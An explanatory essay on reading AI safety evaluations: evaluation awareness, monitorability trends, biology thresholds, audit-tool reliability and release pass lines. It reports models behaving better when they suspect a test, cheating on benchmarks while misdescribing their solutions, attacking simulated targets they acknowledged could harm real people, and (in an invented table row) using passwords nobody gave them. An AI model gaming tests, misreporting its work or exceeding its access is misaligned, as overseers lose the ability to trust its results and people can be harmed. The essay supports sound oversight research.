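Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behave better than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum. The two explanations are better training and evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it may be under test. A model that recognises tests could pass all of them and still behave badly in ordinary use.

In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. AISI published this finding with its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure does not mean that the model was sure, or that the thought changed what it did. Other figures for evaluation awareness count different things. In about 29% of transcripts, the earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview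 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model appeared to connect awareness of a test to a particular choice. The same measure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, so awareness seems to be affecting more choices.

The size of that effect matters more than how often the model has the thought. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *f* of scenarios and misbehaves at a rate *r* when it suspects nothing. If suspicion multiplies that rate by *k*, the dashboard shows

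$$\text{observed rate} = r\,(fk + 1 - f).$$

With *f* = 0.96 and an observed rate of 3.1%, the rate without suspicion depends almost entirely on *k*.

| Effect of suspicion on misbehaviour | Rate when the model suspects nothing |
|---|---|
| None (*k* = 1) | 3.1% |
| Cuts it to a fifth (*k* = 0.2) | 13% |
| Stops it completely (*k* = 0) | 78% |

These are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests. They show that readers can conclude very little from a good score if they know how often a model suspects it is being tested but not how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card offers little or no estimate of this effect.

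A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% without that line and 53% with it). The experiment took a couple of days and used a task chosen because it was likely to show a difference, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Telling a model about a test may also affect it more than if it only suspected one.

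The same post describes how a good score nearly misled peralice, who knew the tests well. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a benchmark that peralice's team was building, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the flagged runs for grading software errors, but a closer look showed that it had misdescribed its solutions. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming test that wasn't designed as a trap. This is one person's account, but it shows why someone needs to read a few of the transcripts behind a good score.

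When a model thinks it is being tested, its good results lose more of their value as evidence than its bad ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's hacking test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. A dashboard that discounts good and bad results equally because "the model knew it was a test" would be too lenient.

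More realistic tests would help, and so would monitoring models in use. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that prerelease tests remain necessary but should no longer be the main means of control, and favours staged release and live monitoring. Monitoring is also getting harder. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. For example, monitors often read a model's written reasoning, but newer models can solve harder problems without writing any. AISI estimates that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared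 with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

### The biology row

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which expert teams used the model to plan difficult research projects and graders assessed their reports. Mowshowitz quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
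- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how original a minor variation was.

Two of these results look alarming, but the other two explain the verdict. A model that saves experts weeks of reading does not replace them if its plans would not work. The estimates of time saved are also based on people's opinions, because nobody repeated the projects without the model.

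Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what result would have crossed the threshold. If nobody decides in advance whether a feasibility score of 5 would count, a company under pressure can explain it away. A single lucky report could trigger a fixed cutoff, so Anthropic could instead describe in advance a pattern that would change its mind, such as several teams scoring above 5 with plans that outside experts consider workable. Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

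Another row shows a result close to a threshold. In September, Anthropic cited as one reassuring sign about Opus 5.5 that its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. In November, Mowshowitz reported an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two measures may not match exactly, but an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 doesn't rule out a true figure of 2 or more. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold.

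### How the tester affects the score

A score can also change because the testing tools did. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, measured this with SimpleAudit, a free tool for comparing the safety of AI models. It uses three models. An "auditor" plays a user and asks probing questions, the model under test replies, and a "judge" grades the conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the best result. With grades $s_i$ in *N* scenarios,

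$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

Suppose one model gets seven 4s and one 0 in eight scenarios, while another gets four 4s and four 3s. Both score 87.5, but only the first has a severe failure. SimpleAudit therefore also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, which is 12.5% for the first model and zero for the second.

To check that scores respond to safety, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with altered copies that no longer refused harmful requests. With capable auditors and judges, a random run of the ordinary model scored better than a random run of its altered copy at least 89% of the time. The model under test had the largest influence on the score, accounting for 52% of the variation that remained after setting the other factors aside. But the auditor (28%) and the judge (25%) also had a substantial influence.

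Stronger auditors produced lower scores for both safe and unsafe models, so a model can look safer just because its auditor was weaker. Weak judges missed serious problems. Of the cases that the strongest judge rated serious, the smallest judge rated 44% as minor or harmless, while the two best local judges did so for about 10%. Averaging repeated runs made scores more stable. For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9.

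In tests using eight scenarios about safety and law in Norway, the score reflected differences between models, but Gautam and colleagues say this does not prove that it predicts safety in real use. When they compared two models for the Norwegian public sector, the safer choice depended on the type of scenario and the measure of risk. They therefore want scores, critical rates, uncertainty and the names of the auditor and judge to appear together, with no overall ranking.

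They also applied their checks to Petri, an Anthropic tool that looks for worrying behaviour and scores it on 38 dimensions, and both tools passed. About a third of a default rubric, the list of things a judge scores, reportedly provided most of the information that distinguished one model from another. If so, a dashboard that gives every dimension equal space devotes most of it to rows that hardly help anyone choose between models. Deleting those rows would still be risky, because a row on which every model does well today might reveal a serious problem in the next model.

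### The reasons behind a low rating

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, a rating its *Risk Report* (2026) bases on eight claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of the training Anthropic actually used, and tests of the models' behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely" only if they do not share a weakness. Evaluation awareness could weaken at least two of them, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would distort both the test results and the experience with earlier models. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common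 than Anthropic believes.

The report also claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed, and that Anthropic could probably limit catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about.

A dashboard would show only the word "low", without showing how much the rating depends on safeguards and how much on the models' limited ability to do damage. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when a more capable model arrives, but a rating based on limited ability could become outdated with the next release. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, so an executive should reassess the risk whenever capabilities jump.

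An outside evaluator's judgement also depends on what it can access. For its check of Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR added a few tests of its own over ten working days. It judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on the model's performance on one research task and on information from Anthropic. METR discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. These terms do not make the findings wrong, but they belong beside the verdict because "externally tested" could suggest that an outsider gathered all the evidence.

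### The case for a firm pass line

Careful judgement takes time, and a company that wants to launch before its competitors has a strong reason to judge generously. As with energy codes and hiring software, a threshold fixed in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away and gives staff who object a stronger case.

A threshold offers less protection if the company can change it. Anthropic's August risk report lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold makes sense when people learn more about a risk, but a company could also do it to let a particular model pass. If the company publishes the verdict under both the old and new thresholds, outsiders can see whether the change affected the decision.

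A pass line is also less useful when a model behaves well only because it recognises the test. It can do harm if a team keeps adjusting a model until it passes, since the adjustments may teach the model to recognise tests rather than to behave well.

A company can reduce this problem by using the pass mark only to block releases. If a model scores below it, the release stops automatically, and only a named person outside the product team can reverse the decision, in writing. A model that scores above it still needs a reasoned judgement before release. This keeps most of the protection against commercial pressure without treating a pass as proof of safety, but it slows releases, including those of some models that would have caused no harm.

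### What outside auditors could change

Outside auditors working to common standards could stop a company from skipping basic checks when it is rushed. If they could see unpublished records, they could also check whether the evidence is as strong as it looks from outside. So far, outside testing has depended heavily on developers agreeing to it. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

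The risk is that meeting the standards becomes the whole job. Accounting firms adopted restrictive software partly because uniform files are easy to defend to inspectors, and AI companies would have the same incentive. An auditor could confirm that a safety team exists, that it ran every listed test and that someone signed each result, without asking whether the model recognised the tests. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors may also hesitate to upset them.

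Much depends on what the auditors have to conclude. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes independent evaluators who work inside a company and test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect a model that went rogue. It is harder to satisfy these evaluators with paperwork, because they can look for an uncovered use or stage a harmless breach and see whether anyone notices. A pilot with OpenAI is a first step towards this arrangement.

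Britain is moving towards shared standards, though AISI does not want to impose them. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help the industry develop good practice that could later inform formal standards. Writing standards too early could lock in today's tests, which would be a particular problem while models are getting better at recognising them.

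### A row that keeps its reasons

The following row is for an invented model. It has room for the reasoning that an ordinary dashboard leaves out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the model use passwords or files that nobody gave it, when they would make a task easier? |
| Result | 12 of 400 runs (3.0%); previous model: 156 of 400 (39%) |
| Effort | 400 different tasks; two engineers spent three weeks making the shortcut tempting; safeguards off |
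| Evaluation awareness | Suspected a test in 240 runs and misbehaved in 1 (0.4%); suspected nothing in 160 and misbehaved in 11 (6.9%; 95% range about 4% to 12%) |
| Pass line, set before testing | No more than 5% of runs in which the model suspects nothing |
| Reviewer's forecast before seeing the result | 10% overall |
| Verdict | Hold the public release; allow internal use with outside passwords and files out of reach |
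| Reason | The 3.0% is low mainly because the model behaved well when it suspected a test |
| Disagreement | The product lead would release the model, because 9 of the 11 cases involved harmless files |
| What would change the verdict | At most 7 bad runs in 300 new ones without suspicion, which would put the whole 95% range below 5% |
| Decided by, and next review | Head of safety; before any increase in the model's access or abilities |

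An ordinary dashboard would show 3.0%, a large improvement on 39%, and probably a green mark. The longer row uses the same 400 runs but leads to the opposite decision. The split by suspicion is not conclusive, because the tasks that raised no suspicion may have been more tempting in other ways. The product lead may also be right about the harmless files, and recording that view lets the head of safety check it against the transcripts.

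Filling in a row like this takes hours, and nobody would read 200 of them before a release. A company could write them only for the few results that could stop the release and keep short rows for the rest. It could also hide the verdict until the person approving the release has read the evidence and written down a decision.
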